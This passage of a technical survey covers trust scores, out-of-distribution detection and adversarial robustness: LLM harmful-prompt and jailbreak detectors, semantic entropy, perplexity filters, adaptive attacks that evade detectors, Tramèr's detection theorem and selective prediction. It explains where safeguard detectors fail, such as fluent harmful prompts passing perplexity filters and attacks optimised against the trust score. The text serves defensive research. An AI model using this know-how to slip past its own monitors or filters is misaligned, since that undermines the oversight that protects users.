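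Hidden states can contain information about harm that a distance score does not use. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of LLaMA-3.1-8B to recognise harmful prompts, reaching F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. Unlike T3, which measures distance from known safe text, these classifiers learn from labelled harmful examples.

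In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied how hidden states change over a prompt. They applied the model's final output matrix to the hidden states of intermediate layers to get a provisional next-token distribution at each layer, then calculated its entropy at every token. Average entropy separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly, but the trend in entropy across tokens separated them better, especially in the middle layers. For example, the sequences (5, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 2, 4) have the same average entropy, but Kendall's $\tau$ between entropy and position is −1 for the first and 0 for the second.

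The trust score tended to fall for harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models but rise in Gemma. Anyone using the score therefore first needs examples of harmful prompts to determine whether a low or high score indicates a harmful prompt in their model. Getting this wrong would reverse the ranking of prompts.

### How far repeated answers agree

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement among several answers to the same prompt. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes three steps:

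1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Group answers with the same meaning, using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong together.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group $c_i$ and calculate the entropy of the totals:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p(c_i)\log p(c_i)$$

If a model gives five equally weighted answers, four for Paris and one for Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50. It is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ. High entropy means low trust. The score rates the answer, and computing it requires several generations per prompt.

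Researchers mostly use semantic entropy to find *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. The AUROC is the chance that a right answer has lower semantic entropy than a wrong one. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two models with three billion parameters on 200 general-knowledge questions each. The AUROC was 0.691 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.892 for Qwen2.5-3B. Counting shared words among the sampled answers gave 0.836 and 0.873. With so few questions, the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear on either model. On another benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.595 for semantic entropy. Its usefulness therefore varies a lot with the model and the test, even on ordinary questions.

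Semantic entropy detected hostile prompts poorly in a project described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026). The project tested the idea that a hostile prompt would make a model refuse in some responses and comply in others. On Llama and Qwen models, the score missed 85% to 98% of the hostile prompts, and consistent refusals accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses. AI agents carried out most of the project, and people had to step in to find degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

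The explanation is still plausible, because a well-trained model may refuse a harmful request five times in nearly the same words, which gives an entropy close to zero. High trust is a reasonable rating of that answer, since the developers wanted a refusal. The score is wrong only if it is supposed to identify the prompt as hostile. A hostile prompt that makes the model comply every time is a more serious problem, since it would also produce low entropy.

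In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) train classifiers on hidden states to estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak from the prompt, before the model generates any answer. Their method is inspired by semantic entropy but uses no sampling.

### Fluent attacks and unusual harmless prompts

Perplexity depends on how common the wording is, not on what the user wants. A harmful request in plain standard English can have low perplexity because it uses common words in a common order. If every token in a harmless sentence in a rare dialect is ten times less probable, the sentence's perplexity is ten times higher. Unusual spelling raises it further because the tokenizer often splits the word into several rare pieces. Distance-based scores have a similar weakness. If the reference set is mostly standard English instructions,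 a harmful request in standard English can be closer to it than a harmless sentence in the dialect.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that technical text, such as code, web addresses and mathematics, naturally has high perplexity. A single threshold may therefore not suit all topics, and perplexity filters will probably catch only attacks that a person would find unreadable.

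Alshaalan and Rodrigues partly tested this by choosing harmless prompts with higher perplexities than the attacks. At the strongest setting, the average AUROC of windowed perplexity fell from 0.833 to 0.804, while the running total's rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.884. A prompt that is difficult throughout can therefore be distinguished from one that changes partway through, at least in some cases. Their harmless prompts came from a multilingual question set and a general instruction set, neither of which targets dialects. The expected penalty for dialect speakers is therefore inferred from how the scores work, and its size is unknown.

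Harmless prompts can also be unusual because they sound dangerous. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their entropy trends separated harmless prompts from harmful ones less well when the two were similar in style. Ganguly and colleagues tested detectors on OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. With thresholds that caught 95% of harmful prompts, the two versions of T3 wrongly flagged 22% and 25% of the safe ones, while relative distance flagged 76%. Among classifiers trained to recognise harm, the rate ranged from 15% for one version of Llama Guard to 89% for MD-Judge.

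A jailbreak detector can have a higher false-alarm rate in use than on a benchmark. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi examines five production classifiers on 150 harmless prompts and objects that none of them has a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Punjabi proposes a test that compares a prompt with harmless paraphrases of it. If the prompt and 19 paraphrases are statistically interchangeable, the prompt has a 5% chance of getting the highest suspicion score of the 20, whichever classifier produces the scores.

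None of these studies uses a single score to report separate AUROCs for ordinary prompts, harmless prompts from an unfamiliar domain, and hostile prompts. Ren and colleagues left out hostile prompts, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues grouped ordinary and unusual harmless prompts together. The OR-Bench prompts are unusual in how dangerous they sound, not in their language or subject.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) comes closest to a full comparison of clean, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. It sets a threshold for each of six signals to give 5% false alarms on familiar clean inputs, then measures each signal's false alarms on clean inputs from an unfamiliar domain and the share of successful attacks it flags in that domain. Its AUROCs compare each successful attack with the same input before the attack. A consistency check called name ablation reached 0.95 on one kind of attack, tested on sentences not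 used to develop the defence. Against small edits to individual characters, it scored 0.46 to 0.48, no better than guessing, while signals based on the model's confidence reached 0.83 to 0.85.

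## Using low trust to detect abnormal inputs

To turn a trust score into a detector, an engineer chooses a threshold and flags every input that scores below it. The threshold usually comes from clean data, because nobody can collect examples of every abnormal input. For example, with 1,000 clean validation images, setting the threshold at the 50th lowest score flags about 5% of clean inputs. The share of abnormal inputs it flags depends on which ones arrive. If abnormal inputs score higher than clean ones, as digits did when PaTAS scored them on a network trained on clothing, the detector flags clean inputs more often than abnormal ones.

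### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean inputs wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. At such a threshold, the trust intervals of Singh and Mishra accepted 12.46% of clothing images given to an MNIST network (the FPR95). A detector with that rate would flag about 88 of the 100 OOD inputs, so only 15% of its 583 alarms would be for OOD inputs.

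The result depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | OOD inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 875 | 450 | 66% |

A better score barely helps at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs in the middle row, there would still be 495 false alarms, and 17% of the alarms would be real. Accepting 99% of clean inputs would cut the false alarms to 99 but let in more OOD inputs, and FPR95 does not show how many more. An engineer who expects OOD inputs to be rare needs the detection rate at this stricter threshold, which is missing from papers that report only AUROC and FPR95.

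In the middle row, the detector still reduces the share of OOD inputs from 1% of everything that arrives to 0.13% of what passes. Catching 88 OOD inputs is worth 495 false alarms only if missing an OOD input is nearly six times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if an alarm makes a camera take a second photograph, and harder if it stops a production line.

Some of the false alarms may still be useful. With a score that also reflects correctness, such as maximum probability, some of the 495 flagged clean inputs would be images that the network had misclassified. The 5% rate holds only while clean inputs resemble the validation images. A change in lighting could push many more of them below the threshold, even if the network still classifies them correctly.

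### Refusing an answer or recovering it

Under semantic shift, an OOD input belongs to none of the network's classes, so the system should refuse to answer. An adversarial input such as the altered panda still has a correct class, and returning that class would be more useful than refusing.

Karunanayake and colleagues include this difference in their definition of *unified robustness*, which covers methods that handle both adversarial and OOD inputs. With $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the OOD detector, they require

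$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \;\text{ for all } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in-distribution} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An altered clean image should therefore keep its original class, while an OOD image should trigger the detector. The survey also includes methods that detect both kinds of input but need different weights or thresholds for each. One example is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues fitted separately to different abnormal inputs.

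Karunanayake and colleagues say that a single mechanism for detecting both OOD and adversarial inputs needs less computation and maintenance than two. They also cite the security principle that the simplest design is the easiest to secure. But one threshold may not suit both kinds of input. Suppose most clean images score above 0.8, OOD images score around 0.5 and adversarial images around 0.85. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the OOD images but accept the adversarial ones. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the adversarial images along with many clean ones. Capelli and colleagues had the same problem when they tested MACS with a single threshold.

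A low score is also not enough to determine how the system should respond. If the system tried to recover an answer for every flagged input, for example by removing fine detail and classifying the image again, it would assign OOD inputs to known classes, which is the mistake the detector was supposed to prevent.

Sometimes the same response works for both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues describes a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which the vision system of a Tesla on autopilot misclassified the white side of a trailer as bright sky. They call this a natural adversarial example because nobody had altered the scene. The image had a correct label, but a car that cannot identify it in time can still warn the driver and hand over control, as it should for an unknown object.

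### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks described so far mostly alter a clean image so that the network misclassifies it. Karunanayake and colleagues note that an attacker can also target the detector, by altering an OOD image until the detector accepts it or altering a clean image until the detector flags it. Enough false alarms may lead operators to switch the detector off.

An *adaptive attack* uses knowledge of the detector as well as of the network. To get a wrong answer past a detector with trust score $S$ and threshold $\tau$, the attacker looks for an alteration that solves

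$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x+\delta) \ge \tau.$$

An ordinary attack leaves out the condition on $S$. Adding it is often easy because the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the trust score, just as for the loss. If an ordinary attack ends at a trust score of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8, the attacker can accept less confidence in the wrong answer to get a higher score. When the trust score is the maximum probability, there is no trade-off, because making the network more confident in the wrong class also raises the score. If a detector contains a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding of colours in feature squeezing, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

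Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten early detectors and evaded all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial inputs lack the intrinsic differences from natural images that the detectors relied on. Their result explains why a test with ordinary attacks, such as those used on TriScore, is weak evidence of security, though it does not establish how later detectors perform.

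### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the attacked image correctly. The proof concerns a detector that either returns a class or rejects the input. The detector is robust on a clean image at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies that image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or returns the correct class.

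From such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a class, return the same class.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for something the detector accepts, and return the class of that. If nothing qualifies, pick a class at random.

Let $x$ be the clean image and $\hat{x}$ an altered version within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Any input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the detector accepts gets the correct class, so if the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its class is correct. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search for an accepted input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ must succeed, because $x$ is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input $x'$, but $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$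 and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so it also gets the correct class.

A number line can illustrate the argument, with a clean cat at 0 and a detector that is robust up to distance 4 from it. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "cat", rejects everything else within distance 4, and accepts a dog at 4.5. For an altered cat at 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4 and can find only cats. For an altered cat at 3, it searches from 1 to 5 and might find the dog, so its robustness is guaranteed only up to distance 2.

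Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move by up to 4 steps in either direction, the search covers as many as $9^{3072}$ images. Nobody knows how to search such a set both efficiently and reliably when the detector is a neural network.

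Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. If it accepted an altered image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one and returned the wrong class, the classifier would have to give that wrong class to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image. One of those points is halfway to the clean image, where the classifier must be right because it is robust at $\epsilon/2$, so this cannot happen. The detector is also slow, and it rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

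Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier would matter, because robust classifiers appear to be limited more by data than by computing power. Training on adversarial images can already bring accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 *training* images to 100%, while accuracy on attacked test images stays much lower. Building the slow classifier from a detector needs no extra training data, so an exceptionally good detector would imply an exceptionally good classifier from the same data. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether more computation could produce such classifiers. Still, a detector whose claimed robustness at $\epsilon$ far exceeds that of the best known classifier at $\epsilon/2$ is either a major breakthrough or less robust than claimed.

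Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The published results for the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against changes of 20/255 per pixel, while the best classifier at the time reached 59% against changes half as large. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 67% and 54%.

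Such figures come from adding up a detector's possible errors. On CIFAR-10, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues misclassified 5% of clean images, wrongly flagged 20% of them and missed 19% of attacks. Even in the worst case, where no two of these errors affect the same image, the detector handles at least 56% of images correctly. The best classifier at half the attack distance reached only 10%. The same detector's MNIST results are even harder to believe, because they allow changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed such large changes could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector can reject genuine 8s without rejecting clean data.

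Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr reads their results as estimates of worst-case performance. The detection rates may well be accurate for those attacks, but the theorem gives reason to doubt that a detector that catches them would resist all attacks.

Defences with mathematically proven guarantees, known as *certified* defences, avoid this problem. One certified classifier is provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% for changes of up to 8/255. For a classifier at 8/255 and a detector at 16/255, the figures are 33% and 32%. In these results, the option to reject inputs lets a defence cover changes about twice as large at almost the same accuracy, which agrees with the theorem.

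The theorem does not cover patches such as the Post-it note, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, a patch in the top corner and another in the bottom corner may each be small, but no single small patch covers both.

### Standard OOD detectors under attack

Many OOD detectors fail on adversarial inputs even when the attack isn't designed to evade them. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, added attacked images to the OpenOOD benchmark and called the extended version AdvOpenOOD. They tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained network. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so none was adaptive. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A patch version could change pixels by any amount, but only within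 a randomly placed square.

The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole:

| Score | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: DeepFool | ImageNet: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
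| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| ODIN | 0.333 | 0.840 | 0.009 | 0.655 | 0.159 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

On ImageNet, the energy score of a PGD image was higher than that of a clean image in about 999 of every 1,000 pairs. Flagging unusually *high* energy scores would therefore catch this attack almost perfectly. This would not work for DeepFool, whose images tend to score slightly lower than clean ones, and an attacker using PGD could evade detection by stopping it earlier.

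The Mahalanobis score shows nearly the opposite pattern on ImageNet, detecting PGD almost perfectly but doing no better than guessing on DeepFool. PGD moves an image's features to values that are rare in clean images, while DeepFool's much smaller changes apparently do not. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis versions with partial success. The attacks were not designed to keep the features ordinary, so this success may not hold against attacks that are.

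They also compared heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network before and after an attack. The maps often changed, though they changed least under DeepFool. This comparison needs the unaltered image, which a deployed system does not have, so it helps describe attacks but cannot yet detect them.

Lorenz and colleagues make adaptive attacks the last of four levels of testing and do not consider resistance to them the ultimate goal of an OOD detector. That is reasonable for a wildlife camera, which may record unknown species but probably has no attacker. When someone gains from getting an input past the detector, testing it only against non-adaptive attacks is not enough.

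### A defence based on smoothing

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) try to make existing scores harder to manipulate. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an input, adds random noise to each and calculates a base score, such as maximum probability, for every copy. It then calculates the median of these scores, $S_{\text{med}}$, and their median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$.

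If five copies score 0.90, 0.91, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.60, the median is 0.90 and the median absolute deviation is 0.02. The outlier at 0.60 has little effect on either. Similarly, to move the median of 25 scores across a threshold, an attacker has to move many of them at once.

ROSS combines the two values with a threshold $S_{95}$, the median score that 95% of clean validation images exceed:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\; S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big)$$

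The constant $\lambda$ is 0.05. If $S_{95}$ is 0.6, the five copies above give a score of 1.65. With a deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the score would be 0.98. An input with a median below 0.6 keeps its median as its score, however stable it is. This prevents the method from raising the scores of OOD images whose scores are stable but low.

Under the ROSS formula, an input's score is above $S_{95}$ exactly when its median is, so a detector with its threshold at $S_{95}$ accepts the same inputs with or without the stability bonus. Yet on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 45.8% for ROSS and 53.8% for the median alone. The figures probably differ because they follow the convention of Zhang and colleagues, in which the OOD inputs set the threshold. That threshold is higher than $S_{95}$, so the bonus can improve the result.

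OOD inputs tended to have less stable scores than clean inputs only on the smallest task, CIFAR-10. With GEN, a form of entropy, as the base score, stability alone had an average AUROC of 0.705 on CIFAR-10, but 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet, where clean images tended to be less stable than OOD ones. On these last two datasets, ROSS performed almost exactly like the median, which suggests that most of its performance comes from the smoothing.

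For the robustness tests, Stoica and colleagues used PGD to raise the trust scores of OOD images or lower those of clean ones. The table gives AUROCs for the attack on OOD images:

| Change allowed per pixel | CIFAR-10: maximum probability | CIFAR-10: with ROSS | CIFAR-100: maximum probability | CIFAR-100: with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.431 | 0.611 |
| 4/255 | 0.251 | 0.700 | 0.218 | 0.528 |
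| 8/255 | 0.038 | 0.527 | 0.057 | 0.375 |

The gains are large, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 they only raise detection on CIFAR-10 to about chance, and detection on CIFAR-100 stays below chance. ROSS also worsens detection on unattacked images. With GEN on CIFAR-10, raising the noise from 0.025 to the standard 0.1 increased the AUROC from 0.189 to 0.543 under the strongest attack but lowered it from 0.912 to 0.847 without an attack.

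These attacks followed the gradient of the base score alone, so they were adaptive against that score but not against ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also ran one attack on ROSS itself, averaging gradients over many random draws of noise. This test was narrow, using CIFAR-10, five noisy copies instead of 25 and a budget of 4/255. ROSS's AUROC was about 3 points higher against this attack than against the standard one.

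Stoica and colleagues argue that this supports their standard test because the averaged gradients are too noisy to help at this noise level. But an attacker who targets ROSS can start from the image that the standard attack produces, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. The adaptive attack did less, which suggests that it could be improved and leaves the robustness of ROSS against a determined attacker largely untested.

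### When OOD detection can be learned

OOD detection has theoretical limits even without an attacker. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an algorithm trained only on clean data can get close to the best possible detector as the amount of data grows. OOD detection is *learnable* for a given set of pairs of clean and OOD distributions if one algorithm can do this for every pair in the set.

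One impossible case arises when the clean and OOD distributions overlap and nobody knows what share of future inputs will be OOD. Suppose there are three groups of images, A, B and C. Clean images fall half in A and half in B, and OOD images fall half in B and half in C. Any sensible detector accepts A and rejects C, so the only question is what to do with B:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Errors if the detector accepts B | Errors if the detector rejects B |
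|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The best choice depends on the share of OOD inputs, but the clean training data look the same in every row. Whichever rule the algorithm uses, it makes nine times as many errors as necessary in some row, and more clean data cannot change this. The difficulty is that the share of OOD inputs is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the algorithm is given this share, and overlap then does not always prevent learning. In the first row, for instance, the algorithm would accept B, and the remaining 5% of errors would be unavoidable.

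If clean and OOD inputs don't overlap, a perfect detector exists, but a learning algorithm may still be unable to find it. Any finite set of clean images leaves gaps, and an unseen image in a gap may be clean or OOD. Fang and colleagues prove that this rules out learning for many detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to detectors of any form and to algorithms that may use as many clean examples as they need, which disproves one of the earlier paper's conjectures.

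As an exception, Fang and colleagues show that a large enough network can learn the task when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But an algorithm could satisfy the definition of learning by memorising each clean image it sees and rejecting everything else, which would take far more images than anyone could collect.

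A guaranteed gap between the clean and OOD distributions is more helpful. If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every clean one, the detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as new examples fill in the clean region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that if the clean region has a limited diameter, an upper limit on the number of examples needed can be calculated in advance. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for nearest-neighbour detectors. These results support using distance scores for far-OOD inputs, but near-OOD inputs may overlap with clean ones.

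The guarantee is hard to use with photographs because filling the space of possible images with examples less than $\tau$ apart would take an impossible number of them. This is one reason detectors measure distance in features instead. But features can remove the gap, as they did for the dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Using only those features for detection leaves the same choice as with group B.

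## What low trust says about generalisation

A network *generalises* when it answers correctly on inputs it did not train on, and those inputs can look quite different from the training data. A detector that catches every OOD input may therefore still predict poorly which answers are wrong. Low trust is evidence of poor generalisation only to the extent that trust scores tend to be lower when the network is wrong.

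### Familiar inputs and right answers

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the answer can be right or wrong. MNIST digits and the pictures of clothing used earlier give an example of each combination:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clean digit that the network reads correctly | A clean digit that it misreads |
| Unfamiliar input | A digit with shot noise that it still reads correctly | A shirt that it classifies as an eight |

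Correctness and conformity scores should agree on the correctly read clean digit and the shirt, but disagree on the other two inputs. How useful a low conformity score is therefore depends on how often inputs like those two occur.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call the two targets the *outlier label* and the *failure label*. In their example, a network trained to tell apes from bears receives an image of an ape of a breed missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether the image is an outlier, but "ape" is plainly the right answer. Most papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's errors, yet they test their scores against the outlier label.

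### The generalisation envelope

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) defines a generalisation envelope based on the network's answers instead of the training distribution. The *problem space* contains all images that show a valid example of one of the network's classes. The *generalisation area* is the part of this space where the network classifies both seen and new images reasonably correctly, and the *generalisation envelope* is the border around that area. The envelope can therefore include a noisy digit that the network classifies reliably and exclude a clean digit that it misclassifies.

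Three kinds of input typically fall outside the area where a network generalises well. Some inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where a slightly misplaced boundary or a little noise can change the answer. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs lie outside the problem space, or in a part of it that the training data hardly covered. Adversarial inputs can lie anywhere outside the area of good generalisation, including in small pockets deep within a class's region where training data were so sparse that the network learned the wrong class.

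A network can still give a correct answer for an input outside the envelope. Lust and Condurache say only that nothing guarantees one there, so a low score means that the answer lacks support, not that it is false. They also warn that, although high uncertainty makes an input more likely to lie outside the envelope, low uncertainty doesn't necessarily make it more likely to lie inside. The high-confidence attacks by Hein and colleagues show that a network can be confident about inputs outside the envelope.

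The envelope usefully connects three fields that had mostly developed separately, but nobody can measure it directly. "Reasonably" sets no minimum accuracy, and checking whether an answer is correct requires the input's label, so every detector must use a proxy, such as distance or confidence.

### The cost of confusing unfamiliarity with error

A filter that rejects unusual-looking inputs can discard many right answers without lowering the error rate if looking unusual is a poor predictor of error. Suppose a network answers 1,000 corrupted inputs with 95% accuracy, and a filter rejects 900 of them because they look unusual, regardless of whether the answers are right. The filter discards 855 right answers and 45 wrong ones. The remaining 100 answers include 5 wrong ones, so the error rate is still 5%.

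| Filter | Inputs rejected | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects unusual inputs, regardless of correctness | 900 | 855 | 45 | 5% |
| Ranks errors moderately well | 100 | 70 | 30 | 2.2% |
| Ranks errors perfectly | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The first filter is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as withholding a right one. Its AUROC for separating clean from corrupted inputs could still be close to 1. PaTAS had a milder version of this problem when it gave low scores to damaged images that the network still classified correctly.

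### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a network answers only when its trust score is high enough. With $m$ for the network, $g$ for the score and $\tau$ for the threshold,

$$(m, g)(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat at the network's overall error rate. With a good score, risk stays low until coverage is high.

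Two invented networks each answer five questions. The table orders their answers from highest to lowest trust and gives the selective risk as coverage grows:

| Network | Order of answers | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| B | right, right, wrong, right, right | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 16% |

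The average is a simple version of the *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower values are better. B is no worse than A at any coverage. Yet A's AUROC, which measures how well trust separates right from wrong answers, is 0.83, while B's is only 0.5. A's is higher because A made a second mistake that is easy to spot, on a question B answered correctly.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because a method that changes how the network trains also changes which mistakes it makes, so a method can improve its AUROC by causing errors that are easy to detect. They found an example in ConfidNet, which adds a module that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. In its original paper, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than maximum probability averaged over dropout runs, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout had also made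 the network more accurate, and the dropout method had the better AURC, by 0.067 to 0.073 on CIFAR-100 and by a very small margin on CIFAR-10.

### Which scores predict errors under shift

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on clean images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes and entirely new classes. The subclass test on CIFAR-100 uses the dataset's broader groups, so a network might learn "tree" from four kinds of tree and then have to recognise a fifth. For entirely new classes, the researchers counted every answer as an error and left misclassified clean images out of the test.

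The table gives AURC as an average error rate for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The mixtures differ in difficulty, so the comparison that matters is within each row:

| Test images | Maximum probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subclasses of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
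| New classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Average risk on the new subclasses was more than twice as high with the Mahalanobis score as with maximum probability. A new kind of tree, for example, may have unusual features, but the network can often still recognise it as a tree. The Mahalanobis score was better on two of the three sets of new classes, where unusual features imply a wrong answer.

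Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method in their comparison beat simple softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. Prabhushankar and AlRegib's results on clean ImageNet images are consistent with this, since margin beat most OOD scores. Jaeger and colleagues also write that the advantage of OOD scores disappears when the new classes resemble the old ones, with one exception, but their own results are more mixed. Mahalanobis beat maximum probability on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, but did much worse on wildlife photographs of animals missing from the training data, with an average risk of 36.0% against 26.7%.

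The study also found that rounding top probabilities to exactly 1, which can hide the high logits of strong attacks, makes maximum probability a less reliable confidence score on clean images too. Computing the transformer's softmax in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.859 to 0.949. Some reported gains over maximum probability may therefore come from avoiding this rounding error.

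### Two scores instead of one

If familiarity and correctness are different, a system can score them separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate classifiers that accept an answer only when an OOD score and a correctness score both pass their thresholds. They test on a mix of clean and OOD inputs, and count an accepted answer as a success only if the input is clean and the answer is right.

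Their first metric, *DS-F1*, is based on two shares. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are successes, and *recall* is the number of successes divided by the number of clean inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test contains 100 clean and 100 OOD inputs, and the network classifies 80 of the clean ones correctly. The system accepts 70 right answers, 5 wrong answers on clean inputs and 15 answers on OOD inputs. Precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100, and F1 is 0.74. Even perfect filtering would reach only 0.89, because the 20 misclassified clean inputs lower recall even when the system correctly rejects them. F1 therefore partly measures the network's accuracy.

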